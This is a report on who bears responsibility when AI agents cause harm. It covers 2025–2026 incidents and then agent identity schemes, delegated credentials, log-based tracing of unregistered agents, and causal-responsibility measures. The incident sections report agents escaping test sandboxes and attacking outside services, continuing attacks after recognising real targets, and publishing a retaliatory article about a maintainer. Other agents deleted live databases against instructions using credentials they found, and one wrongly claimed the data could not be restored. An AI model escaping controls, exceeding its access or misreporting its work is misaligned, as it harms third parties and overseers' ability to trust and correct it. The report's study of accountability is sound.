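Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the incidents at four companies came from one misconfigured environment, they reflect a problem with managing suppliers rather than what models can do. The shared supplier explains why models from competing companies all got out in the same few months, but not why they behaved differently afterwards. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept attacking in all four runs after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Training, which the model developer controls, therefore affected how much harm the open connection caused.

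In late August, Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. By then it was also blaming the models' "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", as SC Media reported in *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. In the January run, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up. A fault in Anthropic's test software kept it going, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, so Anthropic also contributed to that incident as the scaffold builder.

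The incidents harmed organisations that had not agreed to be involved. At one of them, the models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The AI companies did not name the affected organisations, so outsiders cannot ask those organisations for their version of events.

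### One company in nearly every role

OpenAI could not blame a contractor for the Hugging Face incident, because it had trained the models, reduced their safeguards and run the tests inside its own research infrastructure. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had circumvented the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. It called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

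A company can use misaligned models as an excuse, as Nissenbaum described for computers in general. In this case the excuse did not shift responsibility to another party, because OpenAI was responsible for both the models and the controls. Many teams within OpenAI may have contributed, but Hugging Face did not need to work out each team's part to know that the company was accountable.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, OpenAI acknowledged that the incident had affected more outside organisations and services than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved, and had asked the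 AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the model's behaviour.

A company that controls most of the chain also holds most of the evidence and decides when others see it. In May, OpenAI's agents broke into RubyGems, a volunteer-run service that distributes software, but OpenAI revealed this only after the Hugging Face disclosure, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Its agents also took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board, which OpenAI chose not to disclose until Reuters made it public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. OpenAI said in its defence that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It later published a framework for doing so, along with six previously undisclosed examples.

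Having Irregular in the chain as an extra party made blame harder to assign, but Anthropic's warning also reached OpenAI through Irregular within two days. No comparable route existed for a break-in that only OpenAI's own logs would reveal.

### An agent with no known owner

In February 2026 an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wants a human to be answerable for each contribution. The agent then looked into his background and published an article accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh described the incident in his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

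The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold that Shapira and colleagues used in their laboratory. Anyone can install OpenClaw on their own machine, so its developers have no customer list to search. Shambaugh could see which account had written the article but could not trace it to a person, so he could ask only the agent for a correction.

The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously some days later. By Shambaugh's account, the operator described the agent as a social experiment, denied ordering the article, and said the agent had run with very little supervision. The operator had also switched it between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything it was doing. The agent's standing instructions were to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it believed it was right.

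If the operator's account is accurate, they chose the agent's instructions and access and left it unsupervised, so they are the obvious person to blame even though they did not want the attack. Köbis and colleagues' experiments suggest why someone might prefer this arrangement, since a vague goal lets a person benefit from conduct they never had to request. But nobody else can check the operator's account. Shambaugh lost time and his reputation was damaged, while the operator remained anonymous.

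### Two deleted databases

Replit sells a service that writes and hosts software for people who describe what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, which he recovered with Replit's rollback feature.

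Lemkin had reported each step publicly, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days. He called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, offered a refund, and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Replit could add this separation itself because it had built the scaffold and hosted the database. Lemkin could not have added it, though he could have kept a separate copy of the data.

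The PocketOS case of April 2026 resembled the dental firm's but involved more parties. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway held the company's data. Crane wrote on X that the agent had hit a credentials problem in the test system, found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live data. Railway stored the backups in the same place, so they were deleted too. The newest separate copy was about three months old.

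| Party | Its part in the chain | What others said against it | Its answer or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer and user | It had left a powerful key where the agent could find it | Crane said that he had created the key for managing web addresses and did not know it could delete data |
| Cursor | Scaffold builder | Its advertised safeguards had not stopped the command | No public answer as detailed as Railway's |
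| Anthropic | Model developer | Its model had guessed instead of asking | Little part in the public argument |
| Railway | Tool provider | It ran deletions without confirmation, and its keys had no limits | It restored the data and added a delay before deletions take effect |

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the cause as a customer's rogue agent that held a key with full permissions. That was true, but it presented the agent and the customer as the main causes. He also acknowledged that the agent had used an older interface that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. Railway therefore already had a control that would have prevented most of the damage, but had not extended it to every interface. It fixed this after Crane's complaint had spread widely. The frameworks that assign no tasks to tool providers would not have required the fix beforehand.

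The car-rental businesses had no say in any of these choices. For a time, customers arrived whose bookings they could not look up, and PocketOS helped them rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway, the host, limited the loss by recovering the data, but this depended on it being able and willing to help.

Lemkin and Crane both published statements in which their agents admitted breaking instructions, and newspapers quoted these as confessions. The statements are weak evidence of what caused the incidents. A model asked to explain a mistake has only the text that the scaffold sends it, and it writes a plausible answer to a question that assumes it was at fault. The confessions also draw attention to the one participant that cannot pay compensation or redesign an access key.

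### The incidents compared

| Incident | Who held the chain | Who discovered the harm | Who took or received the blame | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests, 2026 | Irregular and four AI companies | Anthropic, months after the first break-in | Irregular, a shared misunderstanding, later also the models | The organisations that the models entered |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI, for its controls and its models | Hugging Face and other outside services |
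| matplotlib, February 2026 | An unnamed operator, using open-source software and several companies' models | Shambaugh | The operator, who stressed the agent's independence | Shambaugh |
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit, with Lemkin as user | Lemkin | Replit | Lemkin, with a refund |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway | PocketOS | Cursor and Railway, according to Crane; the agent and its key, according to Railway | PocketOS and its customers |

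Replit and OpenAI, which each controlled most of the chain in their incidents, made the plainest admissions. This fits the idea that blame is easier to assign when fewer parties are involved, but five cases are too few to test it, and Railway also made a repair although it could have pointed to three other parties. Publicity may explain the companies' responses as much as the division of control does. Replit and OpenAI each faced a complaint it could not deny, because Lemkin had published his conversations with Replit's agent and Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

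No one disputed for long what the agent had done in any of these cases. The parties disagreed about who should have prevented it, and they tended to describe a control that someone else had lacked. Meta pointed to the contractor's settings, Irregular to what the models had not been told to do, and Railway to the customer's key. Each statement can be accurate and still leave out what the speaker failed to do.

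### Cases that never become public

Most of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in how blame is assigned. For example, Google says its model stopped of its own accord, but it has not shared the transcripts. Even an honest company can be wrong about its own records. Anthropic had all the transcripts but missed the January break-in until it was assembling material for METR. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which nobody outside the company could have searched, and found no further cases as serious.

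Two cases show that better accounts are possible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on unsanctioned behaviour during its own tests in August 2026. According to The Record, the institute named the models, counted the incidents, gave the times at which staff detected them and committed to an independent review. Anthropic said it had agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with access to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. An outside investigator with that access can compare what the company and its contractor each knew, which neither company's statement allows.

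The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Lemkin and Crane had large enough audiences to embarrass a supplier, and Shambaugh's readers spread his story. A small firm without followers would more likely write to a support desk. The public cases show that agents can cause these harms and which controls were missing, but not how often either happens. They provide the least information about money. By August neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether any organisation that the models entered was considering legal action. If a host restores a customer's data and credits its account in exchange for silence, or an AI company and its contractor agree privately on who pays for a break-in, there is no public record of how they divided the blame.

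## Tying an agent's action to a person or organisation

Most proposals for identifying an agent's owner when the owner is unknown, as in Scott Shambaugh's case, resemble vehicle registration. Someone verifies a person or company beforehand and links them to the agent, so that others can trace the agent to them after an incident. A newer proposal needs no registration and uses logs that model companies already keep.

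### Identity binding, certification and agent identifiers

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides registration into three parts. Identity binding links an agent to a verified person or company. Certification lets someone make claims about an agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it. An agent identifier is a unique label for one running copy of an agent and can carry its certificates and bound identities.

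The label applies to each running copy of an agent because thousands of customers may use the same product for different purposes. A label for the coding assistant as a product would give the hosting company no information about the dental-software firm. A label for the running copy can also link a sub-agent to the agent that created it, and connect harms that one agent caused at several services. Ordinary login tokens cannot do this, because each covers a single service.

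An agent may need to be bound to several parties, since more than one may have contributed to what it did. Chan and colleagues mention the employee who uses the agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them. An insurer might also have accepted some of the risk. In the database case, a label bound only to the programmer would lead the clinics to the person with the least control, who could become a moral crumple zone. Binding the label to the firm as well would identify the principal, and adding the seller of the coding assistant would identify a company able to stop the agent, though none of these links would establish fault.

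A certificate could have shown the host that the assistant was running with approvals switched off, and the host could then have refused its delete commands. But a certificate is reliable only if the certifier checks what it certifies. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

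Binding also reduces privacy, because somebody has to collect and store the identities, and a thief or an insider may expose them. People who lose their anonymity may face threats, or decide not to report wrongdoing. Attackers could use the labels to find valuable agents and then plant malicious instructions where those agents will read them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs, and also raises the concern that such measures could concentrate power.

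Confidentiality reduces these drawbacks. A trusted intermediary could hold the name behind a label and release it only for a legal claim, much as internet providers give subscriber details to investigators. Registration could also be limited to risky uses, since an agent that only compares hotel prices has little need for an identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) considers identifiers most justified when agents make payments or contact real people.

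People who plan to do harm will not register their agents voluntarily. Websites and other services could refuse unregistered agents, but only if they can distinguish an agent from a person or an ordinary program. Some agents present themselves as ordinary browsers, so a site that required identifiers from agents could not always detect which visitors needed one.

### What a delegated credential contains

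An identifier shows whose agent is making a request, but a service also needs to know what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) lists what a third party should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. A service could not have verified any of these from the key in the dental-software firm's project file.

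Most proposals build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone allow a calendar application to read their calendar without giving it their password. An authorisation server, run by the company that manages the user's account, issues a token, a piece of data that the application presents to the service. If an agent simply reuses the user's token, the service cannot tell whether the user or the agent is acting. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, describes the usual solution, in which the agent sends the authorisation server its own credential together with the user's token and receives a new token that names the user and the agent separately.

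For the tidy-up of the test system, such a token might contain the following.

| Field | What it records | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user for whom the agent acts | The programmer |
| Actor | The agent that presents the token | This session of the coding assistant |
| Scope | The permitted actions and the things they apply to | List and delete databases marked as test |
| Audience | The service that should accept the token | The hosting company |
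| Expiry | When the token stops working | Thirty minutes after issue |
| Signature | Proof that the authorisation server issued the token and nobody has changed it | The signature of the firm's login provider |

After half an hour the agent would need a new token, and the server could refuse to issue one. Cancelling a token sooner is harder, because the service has to check that the token is still valid each time an agent uses it. Reid and colleagues' procurement agent went wrong here because it checked its spending limit only at the start. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks the agent's current authority at each transaction, reserves the amount against both single-purchase and total limits, and then issues a single-use credential. The protocol would have blocked any purchase above the corrected limit of $10,000.

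Payment companies have taken this idea furthest. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's approval as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. If a customer later denies approving a purchase, the merchant can show what the mandate covered. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents.

Stolen credentials weaken all of these schemes, because a thief who uses a valid token leaves the rightful holder's name in the log. Short expiry times and narrow scopes limit the damage, and a token that works only from one machine is of little use to someone who copies it. These defences fail when an attacker steers the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The agent then uses its own valid token from its usual machine, and the action is logged under the name of a principal who knew nothing about it.

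### How authority narrows along the chain

Credentials are harder to design when an agent passes work to a sub-agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs in but not the user. The tool can authenticate the call, but nothing ties the call to what the user authorised.

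Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a working paper on controls that operate while an agent runs, proposes that each party in a chain should act only with authority that everyone above it also has. In the notation of sets, the authority at depth *k* is the intersection of all the authorities down to that point:

authority at depth *k* = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

Here A₀ is what the user may do, A₁ is what the agent may do, and so on down the chain. Suppose the user may read, write and delete, the agent may read and write, and the sub-agent may only read.

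| Party | Its own permissions | What it may do in this chain |
|---|---|---|
| User | {read, write, delete} | {read, write, delete} |
| Agent | {read, write} | {read, write, delete} ∩ {read, write} = {read, write} |
| Sub-agent | {read} | {read, write} ∩ {read} = {read} |

An intersection contains only the permissions that every party holds, so adding a party can never increase authority. If the sub-agent has its own account with permission to read and delete, it can still only read. The user may also delete, but the agent between them may not. This limit prevents the confused-deputy problem. If the sub-agent could only delete, the intersection would be empty and Besanson's design would stop the task.

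The rule works only if the tool provider cooperates, because the tool has to apply the intersection instead of accepting whatever the sub-agent's own login allows. In the database case, the hosting company would have had to read the limits in the token and enforce them.

Some actions need more than one person's authority. A purchase may require an employee's request, a manager's approval and the finance department's release of the money. By default, Besanson requires all of them to have agreed. If a designer wants any one of several people's approval to be enough, as when any senior clinician can authorise an emergency exception, they have to declare this in advance.

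Designers disagree about who should narrow a token's authority. Under OAuth, only the authorisation server can issue a narrower token, and each organisation needs its own server. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an agent identity protocol, treats this as a reason to look beyond OAuth when agents work across companies. In *AgentCap* (2026), the delegating agent instead narrows the token itself and signs the new one. The verifier works back from the last token to the organisation's original grant, checking at each step that the signature is valid, that the authority did not widen and that nobody has revoked it.

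*AIP* claims that exchanging one OAuth token for another leaves no record of the original chain, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token can contain a nested list of the acting parties. The OAuth standard for token exchange allows such a list but does not require it, so either description may fit a given system. *Bounded Agents* adds that listing the parties does not by itself narrow their authority.

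The intersection rule has other limits:

- **Permissions need a common order.** *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that narrowing requires agreement on which permissions are smaller than others, and that this differs from one field to the next. Two companies may not agree on whether permission to archive a record includes permission to remove it from view.
- **Harmless permissions can combine.** An agent that may read documents and may send email can send a confidential document to a stranger without exceeding either permission.
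- **The first grant may be too wide.** *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that a model may choose the scope, while cryptography only stops later parties from widening it.

The last of these limits matters most in the database case. The owner had given the assistant a key that covered the whole account, so every set included permission to delete the live database, and the intersection would have too. A narrower grant would have had to name both the action and the database, and the host did not issue such keys.

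### A record of who did what

Limits on agents' authority help investigators only if someone records how the agents used that authority. Besanson proposes attaching a record with six fields to every action. In the earlier hypothetical variation on the database case, the coding assistant uses one sub-agent to label unused databases and another to delete them.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the deletion |
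|---|---|---|
| Call chain | The original principal and every agent below it | The firm, the coding assistant, the deleting sub-agent |
| Planner | The agent that chose the action | The coding assistant |
| Executor | The agent that called the tool | The deleting sub-agent |
| Tool | The tool it called | The host's delete command |
| Authority | The intersection at that moment | Delete any database in the account |
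| Constraints | Which rules the system checked, and the results | None, because approvals were off |

The last field is the most informative because it would lead an inquiry to the owner's decision to switch off approvals. But this entry does not show that another sub-agent had guessed which databases were unused. That guess is in a different entry, so Besanson requires a tree-shaped record, with each sub-agent's actions on its own branch. If the coding assistant reported only that it had "removed unused databases", the guess would be hidden. Besanson calls this attribution dilution. After several handovers, every action still has a name attached, but its connection to the person who started the work is hard to see.

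Besanson tested the design by simulating a procurement task and measuring how often the system broke its rules. Those results do not show whether the records would help an investigator reconstruct a real incident, especially if several companies each kept part of the tree.

### Tracing an agent that nobody registered

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) start from an agent that is causing harm and carries no identifier. Most capable agents depend on a model that runs on a company's servers. That company, the vendor, generally receives whatever the agent reads and logs it under a customer's account. The victim can't see that account, and the vendor can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm.

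A planted marker connects the two:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authorised body places a marker in something the agent will read, such as a reply to its message, and notes when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to each vendor that takes part.
4. The vendors search their own logs for sessions in that window that contain the marker.
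5. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the customer, or identify the account to the authorised body under a legal process.

The simplest marker is an unusual string, such as a made-up reference code. In the tests, a search of the logs recovered every code that reached the model. Some markers did not reach it because agents often shorten web pages before passing them on. When a language model had condensed the page, the best-placed visible markers still reached the model more than 60 per cent of the time.

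A string is easily lost if an operator rewrites incoming text, so Chocron and colleagues also built markers from ordinary features of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. The authorised body picks several features at random from a long list and keeps the choice secret from the operator. Each feature is common, but few sessions contain the same combination within a few minutes. With five features and an operator who did not try to evade detection, the tests gave these results.

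| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 conversations were under way during the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would add about 150 innocent sessions to the one the vendor was looking for. A stricter test, which required six of nine features to match, cut the rate to 0.20 per cent, or about 20 sessions, but found only 79.0 per cent of marked conversations. The method therefore produces a shortlist for people to review, and a vendor that suspended every account on it would mostly punish the wrong customers.

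Detection is less reliable when operators try to evade it. When the simulated operator knew the list of possible features and altered incoming text accordingly, detection fell to 19.2 per cent in conversations but stayed at 93.9 per cent for web pages. Chocron and colleagues argue that such alterations also make the agent worse at its job, and they measured a clear loss at other settings. The tests used artificial conversations, archived web pages and purpose-built hacking challenges, and no vendor searched its live logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

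This method does not need the operator's cooperation, but the vendor must keep logs, search them honestly and not alert the customer. Chocron and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to show why such a method is needed, since Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic which company to ask. But the case also reveals a weakness. OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so the search request would have gone to the company under suspicion.

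The matplotlib case fits better. A marker can be any passage that the agent read, provided no other session in the time window contains it. The comment in which Shambaugh rejected the agent's proposal might have been enough. He would still have needed an authorised body to make the request, and every company whose models the operator had used would have had to agree to search.

Privacy is a concern here too, because a search covers the conversations of people unconnected to the incident. Chocron and colleagues keep the search inside the vendor and want it to run only on authorised requests and log each one. Their method is less intrusive than universal registration because customers do not have to reveal their identity continuously, but it works only if vendors keep records of what their customers' agents read.

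An operator who runs an open model on their own hardware leaves no vendor log. Chocron and colleagues put such agents outside their scope. They argue that even criminals prefer hosted models because these are the most capable, and cite an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. That preference may weaken as open models improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. When an agent runs on an open model, investigators can still follow payments, network addresses and accounts at other services.

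### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Companies can already use a common standard, OAuth, when one user authorises one agent to use one service. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, has adopted a version of it. But according to *AI Identity*, as of April 2026 no production-ready standard let every service along a chain of several agents trace the authority back to a person.

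Three bodies are working on parts of the problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre is examining how existing rules on identity and authorisation can apply to agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a draft on agent identity that *AI Identity* describes as early-stage. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, wants agents to prove who they are and whom they act for, instead of acting as though they were the user.

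Researchers have produced many designs but have not settled on one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, finds that proposals differ in how they establish delegation and how they enforce limits while an agent runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns against treating the agreement on narrowing authority as settled, because it comes from a few early sources.

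Cost slows the adoption of agent identifiers, particularly because an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first company to pay for one gets little in return. Chan and colleagues point out that tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions help whoever installs them, even if nobody else uses them. A small hosting company would gain more from delaying deletions by a week than from being the first to read agents' credentials. Chan and colleagues expect large platforms to drive adoption, since fake accounts already cost them money. They mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating accounts to stream it.

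In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues judged that it was too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale. They named cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as the open questions. Designs published since address tampering in detail but give little evidence about cost or large-scale use.

### China's national identity layer

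China has gone further than most countries by building a national system, which its builders planned to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system links each agent to a verified person without telling the businesses that deal with the agent who that person is. The paper was written before the launch, so it reports no data on the system's use, and several of the researchers work for organisations that take part in it.

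A person first proves their identity, including through a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency, a reference number in place of the person's name. The person then links each of their agents to that number. When an agent calls a service that requires proof, it presents a credential showing that it is linked to a verified principal.

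| Body | What it holds | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the person's identity | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | Who the person is |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agent's public address | Both the person and the reference number |
| Businesses and other agents | Proof that a verified principal exists | Who the principal is |

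To trace an agent, a legal authority compels the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then compels the ministry to match it to a name. This arrangement, which He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding, addresses the objection that identifiers expose people to companies, since no business holds a name it could sell or leak. A thief who broke into only one of the two bodies would get only half of the link between agent and name.

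The protection against the state is much weaker. Both bodies belong to the same government, and He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier stops an authority with power over both from combining their records. The person traced receives no notice, and no overseer can join the two bodies' logs to check how often tracing happens. He and colleagues concede that a scheme requiring several independent parties to combine cryptographic keys would resist abuse better, though the state would probably choose those parties too. They also discuss the European Union's digital wallet, which protects users from the state by letting them decide what to disclose, but also lets someone responsible for a harmful agent disclose nothing.

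The split also means that a clinic harmed by an anonymous agent could not identify the owner itself and would have to persuade the authorities to start a trace. The trace might lead to someone paid to register agents for others, since real-name schemes have regularly created a black market in verified accounts. If sub-agents share their parent's key, the record would show only that the parent or one of its sub-agents had acted.

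Registration is voluntary, and services that do not require accountability may accept unregistered agents, so the system's reach will depend on how many services require the credential. An agent run from another country may have no credential, and He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them.

### Whose agent acted and whose choice mattered

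Even if everyone adopted an identifier scheme, it would show only whose agent acted, not whose choice caused the harm.

Among the incidents of 2025 and 2026, identifiers would have been most useful in the matplotlib case, where the owner was unknown, and in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI took days to connect to its own agents. They would have added little in the Replit and PocketOS cases, where everyone knew at once whose agent had deleted the data.

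Attribution can distort the argument over who should have prevented a harm if the record names only one party. A credential in the dental-software firm's name would support a vendor's contract term that makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The host's account-wide keys and the AI company's training would not appear in the credential. He et al. note that their own system can likewise identify a specific legal person who is not the one responsible.

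More detailed records help, because an entry showing that no rule applied to a delete command gives investigators a starting point. But they would still have to work out whether a confirmation step, a better-trained model or a key with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss, and credentials don't contain that information.

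## Working out which party's choice caused the harm

The parties can agree on whose agent deleted the database and still disagree about whose decision caused the loss. To settle the disagreement, an investigator needs records of the decisions involved and a definition of causation that works when several of them combine.

### Measures of causal responsibility

Under the but-for test, the simplest definition of causation, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If the owner had left approvals on, someone would have seen the delete command and refused it, so her decision to switch them off caused the deletion.

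The but-for test gives odd results when the outcome would have happened anyway. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters caused the victory, because one changed vote would have reversed it. If he wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody's vote caused him to win.

Chockler and Halpern therefore grade causes by how much else would have had to be different. If *k* is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on this one, then:

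degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, *k* is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. The degrees measure how close each choice came to being decisive, so they need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 election they add up to 6.

Chockler and Halpern's measure matches ordinary judgment fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the social science of explanation, reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of a group that had played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted those judgments better than a simple but-for rule did.

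The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, does produce slices of a whole. To apply it to a harm, imagine the parties making their mistakes one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the party whose mistake turns a harmless situation into a harmful one takes the whole responsibility. A party's share is its average over all the orders. In symbols, with *n* parties:

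share of party *i* = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [v(S and *i*) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other parties, |S| is the number of parties in S, and v is 1 if that group's mistakes alone would have caused the harm and 0 if not.

### The deletion worked out twice

Suppose each of four companies could have stopped the deletion alone, but none did. The AI company could have trained its model to ask before deleting something it could not identify. The seller of the coding assistant could have required approval for deletions. The host could have added a confirmation step, and the dental-software firm could have kept the key out of the project file.

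Avoiding any one of these omissions would have saved the database, so each omission caused the deletion. No other fact has to change first, so *k* is 0 and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives every company a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the four companies could drop their safeguards. The data stays safe until the last safeguard goes, and each company is last in 6 of the 24 orders, so each company's share is 6/24, or 1/4.

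Now suppose the assistant held two keys to the hosting account. The owner had left one in the project file, and the assistant had saved the other during an earlier session, as its seller had designed it to do. It sent both with the delete command, though the host would have accepted either one alone. Removing one key would not have prevented the deletion, so by the but-for test neither party's choice caused it. The owner and the seller can each offer a version of the excuse that Thompson rejected for officials, that someone else would have done it anyway.

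The other two measures both give each key 1/2. Removing the saved key is the only change needed to make the deletion depend on the owner's key, so *k* is 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever key comes first makes the deletion possible, and each key comes first in one of the two orders.

| What led to the deletion | But-for cause? | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
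| Four missing safeguards, any one of which would have prevented it | Yes, all four | 1 each | 1/4 each |
| Five missing safeguards of the same kind | Yes, all five | 1 each | 1/5 each |
| Two keys, either of which was enough | Neither | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three keys, any of which was enough | None | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

Adding more careless parties does not by itself reduce each one's causal responsibility. When a fifth company fails to provide a safeguard, each of the other four could still have prevented the loss, so their degree of responsibility stays at 1. Their Shapley shares fall only because the shares must add up to one. A hosting company that points to four other careless parties therefore shows only that each of them could also have prevented the loss. Alternative routes to the same harm do lower the degree of responsibility, because each route makes the others less necessary.

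People do not always reason this way, as Carro and Lagnado's experiment with the two-component AI suggests.

The Shapley value also depends on how an investigator counts the parties. If the firm's owner and its programmer each omitted a necessary safeguard, counting them separately makes five parties. The firm's total share then rises from 1/4 to 2/5, and the host's share falls to 1/5 although the host's conduct is unchanged.

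Chockler and Halpern's measure also helps explain why companies neglect safeguards. When all four safeguards are in place, the database's safety depends on any one of them only if the other three are removed, so each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/4 for keeping the data safe. When all four are missing, each omission has a degree of 1 for the loss. A company may therefore see the safeguard it pays for as nearly redundant, even though omitting it would be decisive if the other three were also missing.

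The two measures disagree when one cause produces the outcome before another can. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suppose the assistant had sent only the owner's key and held the saved one in reserve. The saved key has a degree of 0, because it played no part in the outcome. A Shapley calculation that considers only which keys would have been enough still gives it half.

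### Finding the decisive step

In these examples, we already know what each party did and what would have happened otherwise. For an agent's run, an investigator has to work that out from a log, a task called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task called Who&When.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions such as finding a fact on the web. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, but Magentic-One's developers designed its five agents by hand. Each annotation gives the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error. The benchmark uses a but-for test, under which an error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have turned failure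 into success. If several errors qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

Three specialists in AI agents spent about 84 hours annotating the logs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first judgments and settled those by discussion. The decisive step is therefore often debatable, even when, as here, the logs are complete and nobody has a reason to hide anything.

Zhang and colleagues then had language models do the same job. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 29 per cent on the generated teams and 12 per cent on Magentic-One. A model that read the log one step at a time found the exact step more often, but still in only 14.2 per cent of cases. For logs of more than about 90 steps, accuracy in naming the step fell to nearly zero. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1,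 did not do consistently better than GPT-4o.

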